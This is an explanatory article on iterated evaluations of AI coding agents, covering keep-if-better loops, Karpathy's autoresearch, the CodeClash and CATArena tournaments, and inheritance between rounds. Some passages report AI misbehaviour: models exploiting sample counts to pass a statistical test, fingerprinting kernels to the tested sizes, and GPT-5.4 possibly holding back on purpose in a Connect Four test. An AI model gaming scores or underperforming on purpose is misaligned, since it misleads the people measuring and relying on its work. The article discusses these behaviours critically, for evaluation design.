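# Evaluations in which AI agents improve a solution over several rounds

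## What is an evaluation in which agents improve a solution over rounds?

In an iterated evaluation, an AI agent makes many attempts at one problem and receives a score after each, usually starting the next attempt from the best version so far. The agent is a language model that can write and run code. This kind of evaluation suits problems where a correct answer can still be improved, such as making a working program run faster. The result is a curve of scores over time, with no pass mark at which the work is finished. Most tests of such agents instead allow one attempt per task. For example, the agent submits one fix for a bug, and the fix passes or fails a set of checks. Running a few hundred such tasks gives the percentage that the agent solves.

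In each *round*, the agent produces one or more solutions, a program scores them, a rule determines which to keep, and the agent receives feedback. A *candidate* is a solution submitted for scoring. The *evaluator* is the program that checks whether a candidate is correct and scores it. The *selection score* is the score used to determine which candidates to keep. The *incumbent* is the best solution accepted so far, and the next round starts from it. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs the loop and manages its input.

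### The keep-if-better loop

The simplest way to select a solution is the *keep-if-better rule*, which replaces the current solution with a candidate only if the candidate's measured score is higher.

```
incumbent = starting solution
best = score of the starting solution
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = the agent's change to the incumbent, given the feedback so far
    result = the evaluator's check and score of the candidate
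    if the candidate is correct and result > best:
        incumbent = candidate
        best = result
    add result to the feedback
return incumbent
```

For a metric where lower is better, such as an error rate, the inequality turns round.

In an invented example, an agent has to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip. The score is the *speedup*, the running time of a reference solution divided by that of the candidate. If the reference takes 6 milliseconds and a candidate takes 4, the speedup is 1.50. The agent starts from a kernel that scores 1.10.

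| Round | Candidate score | Incumbent score before | Decision | Incumbent score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.10 | keep | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.25 | discard | 1.25 |
| 3 | none (wrong output) | 1.25 | discard | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.25 | keep | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 1.50 | discard | 1.50 |

The incumbent's score can only rise or stay level. The loop never measures the incumbent again, so a lucky 1.50 in round 4 stands until a later score beats it, even though the kernel from round 5 may be faster. The rule also threw away the change from round 2, which might have helped in combination with some later change. For example, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a run in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped and began to test pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together.

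To find out how much of the rise from 1.10 to 1.50 is real, someone has to time the kernels on tests that were not used for selection or feedback, such as matrix sizes that never came up in the loop. The result is the *held-out score*. Suppose it is 1.06 for the starting kernel and 1.35 for the final one. The *inflation* of a solution is its selection score minus its held-out score, so the starting kernel has an inflation of 0.04 and the final kernel 0.15. The *overstatement* is the gain in selection score minus the gain in held-out score, which here is 0.40 − 0.29 = 0.11. It equals the final inflation minus the starting inflation. Keeping the best of many noisy measurements is enough to produce some overstatement, even if the agent doesn't try to game the tests.

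Another cause is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without doing what the task intends. In earlier Prime Intellect runs, models exploited their freedom to choose the number of samples to get past a statistical test. *Fingerprinting* is writing a solution that recognises the tested settings and performs well only on them, such as a kernel with a fast path for the four matrix sizes in the test and a slow one for every other size. For hardware tasks, results can be checked against the *hardware limit*, the fastest time a chip could reach on a task given its computing rate and memory bandwidth. If that limit is 2.4 milliseconds in the example, a kernel that does all the work cannot achieve a speedup above 2.5, so a measured speedup of 3.0 means that the timing is faulty or the kernel skips part of the work.

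### Autoresearch

The simplest current example of a keep-if-better loop is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small code repository that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, published in March 2026. Karpathy proposes giving an agent "a small but real LLM training setup" and letting it experiment overnight. The agent tries to improve the training recipe of another, much smaller language model.

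The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the small model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) and the training loop, and it may change anything in that file. It may not change `prepare.py`, which contains the data preparation, the fixed constants and the evaluation. The human writes `program.md`, a page of instructions in ordinary English. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) sets its agents the same task with more detailed rules. A run that crashes, runs out of memory or exceeds its time limit counts as a failed experiment, unless the cause is an obvious bug that the agent can fix quickly. The agent may not change the time budget, the data loader or the evaluation function, and it may not install new packages. Karpathy's version relies on trusting the agent to leave `prepare.py` alone, since he tells users to start the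 agent with its permission checks off and the file is protected only by a note not to modify it.

Each experiment trains the small model for five minutes by the clock, not counting start-up, and then measures validation bits per byte on text outside the training data. For a text of B bytes, cut into tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the measure is

val_bpb = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that scores 1.0 would need one bit on average to encode each byte, and lower is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair if the agent changes the size of the vocabulary. The five-minute limit does similar work for everything else. A larger model learns more from each training step but gets through fewer steps in the time, and the final score reflects both.

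The agent keeps the change if val_bpb has gone down and reverts it otherwise. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night. In his announcement, reproduced in *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* (Garry's List), Karpathy describes the agent adding commits to a branch of the repository as it finds better settings. The incumbent is the latest state of that branch.

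*Beneath the Diff* (2026) gives paraphrased examples of kept changes from logs of the same framework. In iteration 14 of one run, the agent raised an optimizer constant from 0.95 to 0.97. In iteration 27 it changed the method of normalising the model's internal signals, and in iteration 39 it gave the model fewer, longer passages of text at a time.

The published results come from a larger version of this set-up. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports about 700 experiments in two days, of which 20 (roughly 3%) yielded improvements. At twelve experiments an hour, 48 hours would allow only 576, so either the run lasted longer than that or the set-up differed from the public one. When Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a larger model, training became 11% faster.

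That figure matches an entry in the records of nanochat, the codebase that Karpathy simplified to make the autoresearch script. In *nanochat*, Karpathy (2025) keeps a table of "time to GPT-2". This is the number of hours a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. According to the project's log, *Leaderboard*, the record fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on 9 March 2026, and all the improvements came from "a private version of autoresearch". That version worked on a 12-layer model, while the public default has 8 layers, and the changes also worked on the 24-layer model that holds the record.

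Such a record should be checked for luck, because scores vary between runs. For the previous record, Karpathy ran the same command seven times and got CORE scores between 0.251 and 0.268. Three runs missed the 0.2565 threshold, but the record was based on the mean of all seven, 0.2571. The new recipe scored much higher, averaging 0.2690 over five runs, even though it trained on less data per model parameter. Its margin on validation loss was small (0.71808 against 0.71854), so Karpathy did not shorten the training further. Still, the gain held on a model twice as deep and appeared on CORE, which the public version of the loop never uses for selection, so the 11% is more believable than a selection score alone would be.

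Some of the 20 changes may not have helped. In *Auto-research*, the newsletter writer adlrocha notes that some gains from one session failed to replicate in the next, and quotes Karpathy himself as saying "These things are fragile." In another training contest, Prime Intellect took a finished set of accepted changes, removed them one at a time and retuned some settings. This improved the record by about 20 training steps, because some of the changes had been making the result worse.

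Critics objected that the idea is old, since automated machine learning (AutoML) has for years run loops of experiments to choose a model's architecture and settings. Karpathy replied, as Kahn reports, that the older methods were far weaker, because here a language model writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. The loop of proposing a change, measuring the result and keeping the better version is indeed old, but a language model now proposes the changes, whereas AutoML systems mostly relied on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Still, a conventional tuner would also find a move from 0.95 to 0.97, probably at lower cost. The case for the agent therefore rests on changes to the code that nobody had listed in advance as options.

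The pattern spread quickly because little of it is specific to language models. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reduces it to a fixed dataset, a fixed metric and one editable file. Its agents started from a stub that returned no answer and built a program that aligns text with recordings of Quran recitation. The best program did about ten times better on held-out data than a pipeline refined by hand for months, and it has replaced that pipeline in the live application. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, applied a variant of the pattern to Liquid, the company's template engine, with a reported result of 53% faster parsing and rendering (Willison, 2026).

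### Three families

Autoresearch is a keep-if-better loop, in which the agent keeps one current solution and builds each new attempt on it. Attempts the agent discards are removed from the code, though they may remain in its notes.

Some searches keep an *archive*, a stored collection of earlier solutions, with their scores and ancestry, from which later rounds can start. With an archive, the losing kernel of round 2 in the table would stay available, and the search could return to it once the kernels developed from round 4 stopped improving. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) paired a language model with an evaluator and a database of short programs, and found new constructions in combinatorics. Its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to whole code files, and its results included faster kernels and a better algorithm for multiplying small matrices.

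In tournaments between agents, the score depends on how well each agent's program does against the others. Each agent writes a program, such as a player for a strategy game, the programs play each other, and the agents revise them between rounds. Results are commonly summarized with an *Elo rating*, a number fitted to match results so that rating differences predict win rates. An unchanged program can lose rating because its rivals improved, whereas a kernel's running time doesn't depend on other agents' kernels.

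### Finding a solution and measuring an agent

People can use any of these loops to find a good solution or to measure the agent that finds it. The two uses look the same while the loop is running, but a design that is right for one can be wrong for the other.

Someone who wants a faster template engine needs only one good result. The agent can copy the idea from a website or find it through luck that a second run might not repeat, provided the final code holds up on fresh tests. Copying and luck do matter when the goal is to measure how capable the agent is, because either would wrongly count as skill.

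Karpathy suggested in his announcement that people could compare "the research progress of different prompts, different agents", but autoresearch as published is designed to find better models. Because each training run lasts a fixed five minutes, the agent searches for the best model its GPU can train in that time. Karpathy accepts that this makes results from different machines incomparable. Autoresearch also uses the same val_bpb both to select changes and to report progress. Finally, one night's run produces a single curve, which doesn't show how much the results would vary from night to night.

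Prime Intellect adapted this kind of loop to measure agents, and nearly all of its changes would make little sense if the aim were to find a good solution. The task was to train a small GPT model to a fixed validation loss in as few steps as possible. The agents had to start from a baseline of 3,290 steps, although people had already claimed a record of 2,600. They had no internet access, because agents in earlier experiments may have relied too heavily on ideas that others had submitted. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times with random seeds it could not change. A locked script accepted the claim only if the average loss beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect made 153 runs across 18 models, with at least three for most models.

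The best result, from Claude Fable 5, was 2,726 steps. The human record was better before the experiment began, so the solution is of little use. The result is still informative as a measurement, because the agent closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and that record without seeing how people had achieved it.

Even this evaluation keeps some practices from the search for a solution. Prime Intellect took each model's best run after 24 hours and let it continue if it looked promising, so the final table compares runs that lasted from 0.6 to 8.7 days. After one day, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had reached 3,100 steps, ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 3,125. In the final table, Kimi K3 is ahead, with 2,930 steps to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro's 3,058. Kimi K3 also appears a second time with a different harness, where its best result was 2,974, so the figures reflect the model and its harness together.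 Prime Intellect also provides a comparison at equal budgets and warns that results vary a lot from run to run.

Bespoke Labs runs AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 machine-learning research tasks. Every model gets a 24-hour window and the same standard harness. The agents see validation scores as they work, but their ranking depends on how quickly they reach solutions that do well on hidden tests. The order of the models also changes with the length of the window.

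## How do tournaments between agents' programs work?

In a tournament between agents' programs, each agent writes a program that plays the game in its place. Some other evaluations have language models play directly, as in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates 39 models on chess, checkers and other games. Writing a program is closer to ordinary software work, because the agent has to put its whole strategy into code before the match begins.

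Tournament designers need a game and some opponents, but no reference solution. The task stays difficult as long as the opponents keep improving. However, a win shows only that one program was better than another, so drawing conclusions about skill or progress takes some care.

### A round of CodeClash

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) sets eight language models against each other in six programming games, called arenas. In BattleSnake, snakes compete for survival on a grid. In Core War, assembly programs fight in shared memory. Programs capture territory in Halite, fight tank duels in RoboCode, and control teams of robots on a grid in RobotRumble. The sixth arena is no-limit Texas Hold'em poker.

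Each agent gets its own copy of a codebase that contains the game's documentation, the game engine and a simple working program. Each round goes as follows.

1. In the edit phase, the agent has at most 30 turns to change its codebase. In each turn the model writes a short thought and one terminal command, and then sees the output. It may also spend at most one dollar per round, a limit that practically never mattered.
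2. In the competition phase, the harness copies both codebases into a separate container, checks that the programs run, and plays them against each other, usually 1,000 times. The program with more wins takes the round. In poker, the money won decides.
3. The harness copies the game logs into both codebases, and the next edit phase begins.

The model has no memory of earlier rounds except what it wrote into its files. It can't see the opponent's code, so it has to work out the opponent's strategy from the logs.

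In CodeClash, each new round starts from whatever the agent last submitted, even if that version lost to an opponent that the previous version had beaten. To return to the older version, the agent has to restore it itself.

If only one program passes the check, its agent wins the round. There is no minimum margin of victory, so one of two equally strong programs would nearly always win the round by luck. Over 1,000 games, each program's number of wins would have a standard deviation of about 16. Yang and colleagues tested whether a player's position gives it an advantage by running two players that never edited their code for 25 rounds in every arena. They found an advantage in only one arena, which is not among the six, and the harness now shuffles the order of players.

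A tournament lasts 15 rounds, and the agent that wins more rounds wins the tournament. If they win the same number, the agent that won a round most recently wins. Eight models form 28 pairs, and each pair played 10 tournaments in each of the six arenas, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

### From wins to ratings

To summarise the results, Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo ratings. Each language model i has a strength sᵢ, and the chance that i wins a tournament against j depends only on the difference:

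P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If wᵢⱼ is the number of tournaments that i won against j, the fit picks the strengths that maximise the sum, over all pairs, of

wᵢⱼ log P(i beats j) + wⱼᵢ log P(j beats i)

The traditional Elo method updates ratings step by step as results come in, which makes them depend on the order of the games. This fit uses all results at once, so the order doesn't matter. The last step converts strengths into the familiar scale with R = 1200 + (400 / ln 10) × s, which turns the formula for the win probability into

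P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an overall rating of 1389, 166 points above its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, at 1223. It should therefore win about 72% of 15-round tournaments against Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over the arenas, because 1 / (1 + 10^(−166/400)) ≈ 0.72. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is 29 points, which gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of only 54%.

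| Model | Overall | Core War | RobotRumble | BattleSnake | Halite | RoboCode | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1423 | 1470 | 1408 | 1361 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1293 | 1339 | 1522 | 1409 | 1599 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1309 | 1357 | 1576 | 1338 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1361 | 1253 | 1111 | 1033 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1092 | 1369 | 1185 | 1217 | 1429 |
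| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 1044 | 1115 | 1186 | 1315 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 1016 | 833 | 824 | 1033 | 886 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 1057 | 860 | 784 | 890 | 945 |

The overall ratings have a statistical uncertainty of 16 to 20 points. When Yang and colleagues resampled the tournaments at random, about 98% of pairs of models kept their order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed first in roughly 90% of the samples.

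Resampling doesn't account for the choice of arenas, though, which matters more at the top of the ranking. No model leads in every arena. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is first in three arenas but fourth in poker, while GPT-5 mini is second in poker and last in Core War. Much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall lead comes from Core War. On a plain average of the other five arenas, GPT-5 would be ahead of it by about 50 points (1432 to 1382).

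### Do the agents learn from losing?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but under a third of the rounds immediately after a loss. o3 won 65% overall and 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won fewer than 15% of the next rounds, and every other model won fewer than 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot reconsider a strategy that has failed.

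A model's win rate can drop sharply after a loss even if adaptation plays no part, because a loss is also a sign of a strong opponent. The drop therefore needs a further check before it can be treated as evidence about adaptation. For example, a hypothetical model that never changes its program might win 90% of rounds in half of its tournaments and 10% in the other half, for 50% overall. Because most of its losses would come in the hard tournaments, it would win only 18% of the rounds that follow a loss. Real CodeClash tournaments are similarly lopsided, with one side often winning nearly all the rounds.

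The agents' actions during the edit phase provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 label these actions and checked 100 of the labelled records by hand, with 88% to 94% agreement. Every model except the two Claude Sonnet models made edits unsupported by any log or test in more than 65% of rounds. In BattleSnake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for a loss in 46% of rounds, often after reading only the first lines of one log. It was the only model that tested its changes in most rounds (56%).

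So the agents often revised their programs more or less blindly, but it is less clear how much this hurt their results. The model o3 had almost the worst record on these measures, with unsupported edits in nearly 80% of rounds and tests in about one round in five, and it still came third. Yang and colleagues also did not find a correlation between win rates and the number of files, lines or turns that a model used.

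Core War also allows more than two players, and six of the models played 20 tournaments in which all six competed together. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% with two players. Part of this increase comes from having more players, since a winner picked at random each round would change 83% of the time with six players and 50% with two. In both kinds of tournament, the winner changed much less often than it would at random. The six models finished in the same order as in the two-player games, except that GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast swapped places.

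### Showing the opponent's code

In one variant, each agent received a read-only copy of the code its opponent used in the previous round. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played 10 tournaments per pair under this rule.

| Model | Rounds won | Change from hidden code | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
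| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

The model that looked the least gained the most. The paper's main text places this experiment in Core War, but its appendix places it in Halite. Halite is more plausible because GPT-5 is the stronger of the top two models there, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 442 points ahead in Core War.

The design can't show whether reading the opponent's code helps in general. Both agents could read each other's code, and one's win is the other's loss, so the changes have to cancel out (as they nearly do here, at +0.5 points after rounding). An agent may have learned something useful but lost the benefit because its opponent could read its code too.

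*RevengeBench* (2026) avoids this by keeping the opponent's program fixed. An agent revises its own program over five rounds of 30 games each. In one condition, it has only the rules. In another, it also has a reconstruction of the opponent's code, which a model produced based on the opponent's play. In a third, it has the real code. Because the opponent never changes and cannot read anything, the conditions differ only in the information the agent has.

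### Human programs as opponents

Yang and colleagues also built two ladders of human-written programs, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. They ranked the programs by playing every pair against each other. A model starts with the code of the weakest human program and moves up the ladder, playing seven rounds against each opponent. To advance, it has to win the last round and enough of the others. The main text requires a majority of the seven, while the formula in the appendix requires only three. The model keeps its code from one opponent to the next, and its score is the rank of the highest opponent it beat in the best of five runs.

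| Model | RobotRumble ladder (58) | RobotRumble rating | Core War ladder (264) | Core War rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 1423 | 205 | 1641 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 1293 | 201 | 1199 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 1044 | 233 | 1043 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 1092 | 260 | 926 |

It is unclear which end of the ladder is the top. According to the appendix, the ranks run from weakest to strongest. If so, GPT-5 mini would have beaten all but one of the human RobotRumble programs and almost all the Core War programs, even though it has the lowest Core War rating of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far ahead of every other model in Core War, would have stopped 55 places below GPT-5 mini.

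The results make more sense if rank 1 is the strongest program, as on an ordinary leaderboard. The best scores then mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the bottom 16 of 58 programs in RobotRumble and GPT-5 beat the bottom 64 of 264 in Core War. On this reading, the order of the models roughly matches their ratings, and they remain far behind the best human programs, as Yang and colleagues say. However, the appendix calls a move from 260 to 262, after a change of harness, a slight improvement, which suggests that higher numbers are better. The description of the ranks is probably a mistake, but the two readings imply very different results, so anyone who wants to cite the ladder should ask for the raw results first.

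The abstract makes the stronger claim that top models lose every round against expert human programmers. It is based on a narrower test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against a single expert-written bot. On either reading of the ladder, each of the four models got past at least two human programs in each game, so the claim can only be true of strong human programs.

The claim is also about models from 2025. The abstract of *CodeClash* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats it with the same number of models and tournaments, and the public leaderboard dates from November 2025. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) trains a smaller model on a teacher model's tournament records, rewritten as explicit steps of observation, thought and action. If newer models train on such records, a higher rating in these six arenas may partly reflect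 familiarity with the arenas.

### CATArena

CodeClash counts all 15 rounds equally, so an agent can win by starting well or by improving. In *CATArena*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Their agents write programs for Gomoku (five in a row), Texas Hold'em, chess and bridge. In two other tasks, the agents have no opponents and try to produce faster code. After each round, every agent sees the complete logs, the leaderboard and all the other agents' code. The main experiment has four rounds.

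The scores come from a matrix of win rates between programs. With M agents and N rounds, there are M × N programs, and in principle each plays all the others. The entry W(i,n; j,m) is the win rate of agent i's program from round n against agent j's program from round m. For example, six agents and four rounds give 24 programs, each with 23 opponents.

The first-round score is the average of W(i,1; j,1) over all other agents j. It measures how good an agent's first program is compared with the other first programs. To measure improvement, Fu and colleagues calculate Gᵢ(n), the average win rate of agent i's round-n program against all other versions from all rounds. They then fit a straight line to Gᵢ(1), Gᵢ(2) and so on. The slope of the line is the improvement score:

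slope = Σ (n − n̄)(G(n) − Ḡ) / Σ (n − n̄)²

where n̄ and Ḡ are the averages over the rounds.

Suppose an agent has G values of 0.40, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.58 in rounds 1 to 4. The average round number is 2.5 and the average G is 0.49. The numerator is (−1.5)(−0.09) + (−0.5)(0.01) + (0.5)(−0.01) + (1.5)(0.09) = 0.26, and the denominator is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. The slope is 0.26/5 = 0.052, so the agent's win rate rises by about five percentage points per round. Fu and colleagues prefer the slope to the difference in G between the first and last rounds because one broken submission in either of those rounds would distort the difference more.

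The main finding is that first-round skill and improvement are not strictly correlated. The results below are for six models in the same minimal harness.

| Model family | Gomoku, first round | Gomoku, slope | Hold'em, first round | Hold'em, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.88 | +0.030 | 0.58 | +0.072 |
| Qwen3 | 0.85 | −0.196 | 0.20 | +0.019 |
| GPT | 0.48 | +0.012 | 0.16 | +0.025 |
| Doubao | 0.33 | −0.046 | 0.04 | −0.011 |
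| Gemini | 0.25 | +0.156 | 0.01 | +0.024 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | +0.014 | 0.01 | +0.006 |

In Gomoku, Gemini started near the bottom and improved fastest, while Qwen3 started near the top and got much worse. The correlation between starting score and rate of improvement is about −0.55. In Hold'em it is about +0.89, mostly because Claude is first on both. Nearly every model did badly in chess, and none in this group had an upward trend. Claude won 90% of its first-round chess games, but its win rate then fell by about six percentage points per round.

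This shows that a good first program doesn't guarantee improvement, but it is weak evidence for the larger claim that improvement is a separate kind of ability. An agent that begins at 0.88 has little room to rise, and one that begins with an unluckily bad program is likely to do better next time regardless of its skill. Fu and colleagues also ran the main experiment only once, although they repeated the first two rounds four times and found that the agents' ranking stayed much the same. Four points are also too few to estimate a slope precisely. Even for the fairly steady climb in the worked example, the slope's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to +0.13, under the usual assumptions for fitting a line.

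With open code, the agents' scores in Hold'em and bridge moved closer together over the rounds, which Fu and colleagues attribute to weaker agents copying stronger ones. But access to other agents' code didn't help every agent. In a separate comparison over two rounds of Gomoku, Claude's score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 with everyone's code but fell to 0.52 with only its own logs. Gemini's score rose from 0.23 to 0.79 with only its own logs but fell to 0.12 with everyone's code. Swings this large suggest that a single revision can greatly improve or badly weaken a program, so the comparison would need many repeats to settle which kind of feedback is better.

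### Why tournament scores are relative

Adding 100 points to every Elo rating changes none of the predicted win probabilities, so each evaluation has to choose a reference point for its scale. CodeClash sets the average of its eight models to 1200, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating of 1389 means it is 189 points above that group's average. Without the two weakest models, its rating would drop to about 1316, even if its programs and the gaps between the remaining models stayed the same. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* sets the lowest-rated model in each game to zero. Gemini 4 Carbon leads in chess with 1648 points on that scale, and its rating would rise if a model weaker than the current lowest-rated one joined.

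The gap between two programs' ratings can also depend on which other programs are in the tournament. A single rating per program can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose each of these wins happens 80% of the time. Fitting ratings to these results gives all three programs the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning every match, which is off by 30 percentage points. If C drops out, A's rating is 241 points above B's. Such cycles are familiar in Core War, where programmers use the names paper, scissors and stone for types of program that tend to beat one another in a circle. Cycles also allow an agent to keep finding ways to beat its latest opponent without ever writing a better program overall.

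*SWE-Duel* (2026) describes a tournament from the summer of 2026 with more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Ten participants met each other once, in 45 matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined later and played only five of the ten. The Bradley–Terry fit can still place it among all ten, because the strengths of those five are already known. But if Gemini's style suits those five opponents, its rating will be too high, and the error could not be detected from those five results.

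Win rates can also hide progress. If two evenly matched agents improve at the same rate, each will win about half of its rounds against the other throughout a tournament, even if their final programs would beat their first ones 90% of the time. In CodeClash, GPT-5's win rate fell over the course of a tournament while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose. GPT-5's programs may have got worse, or they may have improved more slowly than its opponents' programs.

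CATArena deals with this by playing old versions against new ones. Each of an agent's programs faces almost the same set of opponents, so the agent's scores rise if its programs improve. The opponents still come only from the agents that took part. Fu and colleagues ran a second group, in which the best agent from the minimal harness met four commercial coding agents. Its first-round score in Gomoku was 0.00, although no agent in the first group had scored below 0.23. The score doesn't show whether the commercial agents' programs were far stronger or this agent's first program was very weak.

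### Fixed opponents

Scores against an opponent that never changes can be compared across rounds and entrants. The human-written programs on the CodeClash ladders don't change, so if one model gets further in 2027 than another did in 2025, under the same rules and with the same number of runs, weaker opponents can't be the reason.

Connect Four offers an even firmer reference because computers have solved it completely, showing that the first player can always force a win. In spring 2026, an experiment gave four coding agents three hours and one consumer graphics card each to build a Connect Four player in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Each agent made eight attempts. The finished players then competed in a round-robin tournament that included a perfect solver. The agents got no tournament results to learn from, so only the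 scoring resembles CodeClash.

The players built by Claude Opus 4.7 beat the solver in seven of eight attempts when moving first. None of the other agents (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) managed more than two wins. The first player can beat a perfect opponent only by preserving its forced win on every move, so this result is meaningful regardless of how strong the other entrants are. However, it covers only one line of play, and a program could play that line perfectly but blunder in others.

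Some of the players built by Claude Opus 4.7 were rated higher than the perfect solver. This can happen because the rating also counts games against weak players. The solver makes no mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily play the moves most likely to cause mistakes by its opponents, so an imperfect player may win more games against the rest of the field. The rating therefore measures success against the entrants, even when one of them is perfect, and the direct result against the solver is a better guide to absolute strength.

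A fixed opponent also becomes less useful as agents improve. No leading agent could do the Connect Four task reliably in January 2026, but by April it was close to saturated. The experimenters suggest harder games such as Othello as a next step, although much larger games have no perfect solver to serve as the reference.

Results against a fixed opponent also don't show whether an agent did its best. GPT-5.4 used far less of its three hours than the other agents did. In 16 further attempts, some with shorter prompts that looked less like a test, it used much more of the time, and its players seemed somewhat stronger, though the difference was too small to be conclusive. It may have been holding back on purpose in the original attempts. A Claude model had also helped write the original prompt, and the experimenters accept that this may have favoured the Claude agents.

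## What passes from one round to the next?

Every iterated evaluation must specify which solution the next round starts from and what the agent learns about earlier rounds. A CodeClash agent starts each round with its own last program and the logs of the games it played, while a CATArena agent also gets everyone else's code. The four common starting points are a single incumbent, a parent picked from an archive, a merger of several agents' best changes, and a public baseline that any participant may improve.

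### A single incumbent

Autoresearch keeps one incumbent, the best version so far, and so does the loop that Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use for their experiments in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*. In each round, their agent proposes a new approach, refines the incumbent or repairs a fault in it. Keeping one version takes little bookkeeping and focuses all the effort on it. But a change has to beat the incumbent within one round, so a redesign that would need three rounds of repairs to overtake the old code is discarded after the first.

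Agents also throw away good changes by mistake. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents writing GPU kernels sometimes reverted a helpful change because an unrelated bug had made the run fail. If the harness keeps only the incumbent, agents can't recover that change in later rounds.

*AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for data-science contests that keeps three incumbents at a time. Each new agent (a *child*) competes only against the incumbent in its own slot. Most children start with a copy of a parent's workspace, including its code, notes and a record of its attempts. The copy leaves out only what the parent itself inherited, so each child sees just one generation back. The child first re-runs the parent's best configuration to reproduce its result, then runs about three experiments of its own. Its score is the best result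 it recorded.

Children with a parent won 505 of their 714 decided contests (71%), while children that started from scratch won 8 of 45 (18%). This gap overstates the value of inheritance, because a child that reproduces its parent's result starts about level with the incumbent, while a child without a parent has three experiments to match the progress of the whole search so far.

A separate control gives a fairer estimate. Tan and colleagues ran the system on 16 data-science contests hosted on Kaggle and measured the average share of human teams it outranked.

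| Set-up | Human teams outranked |
|---|---|
| One long-lived agent | 61.2% |
| Every agent starts from scratch, same stopping rule as AGENTGA | 65.8% |
| Every agent starts from scratch, full budget | 67.3% |
| AGENTGA with inheritance | 71.1% |

Inheriting earlier work adds four to five points over repeated fresh starts, which add about as much over a single long run. Some of the gain from inheritance may come from the instructions, because attempts that inherit work are also instructed differently, for example to remove one component at a time. Tan and colleagues accept that their results don't isolate the effect of inheritance.

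### An archive with a choice of parent

CompoundingKernel, a system from Amazon, keeps every correct kernel it has produced for a problem, along with each kernel's timings and parent. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on SOL-ExecBench, an Nvidia benchmark with 235 kernel problems. On 11 November 2026, it ranked first on all three public leaderboards it had entered.

Each problem has one controller, a language model that searches the archive with database queries. The controller picks a parent, or asks for a design from scratch, and writes one direction to try. A child agent then makes that change and stops at its first correct kernel, which goes into the archive. As soon as a child finishes, the controller starts another. Neither the controller nor the children keep any memory between sessions, so all their information about the search comes from the archive. Qu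 and colleagues could therefore stop all the agents, repair the harness and restart without losing progress, and they did so more than a dozen times.

A formula can also choose the parent. Qu and colleagues compared their controller with a coded search tree that gives each kernel n the priority

priority(n) = speedup(n) / best speedup + 0.7 × √( ln(N + 1) / (children(n) + 1) )

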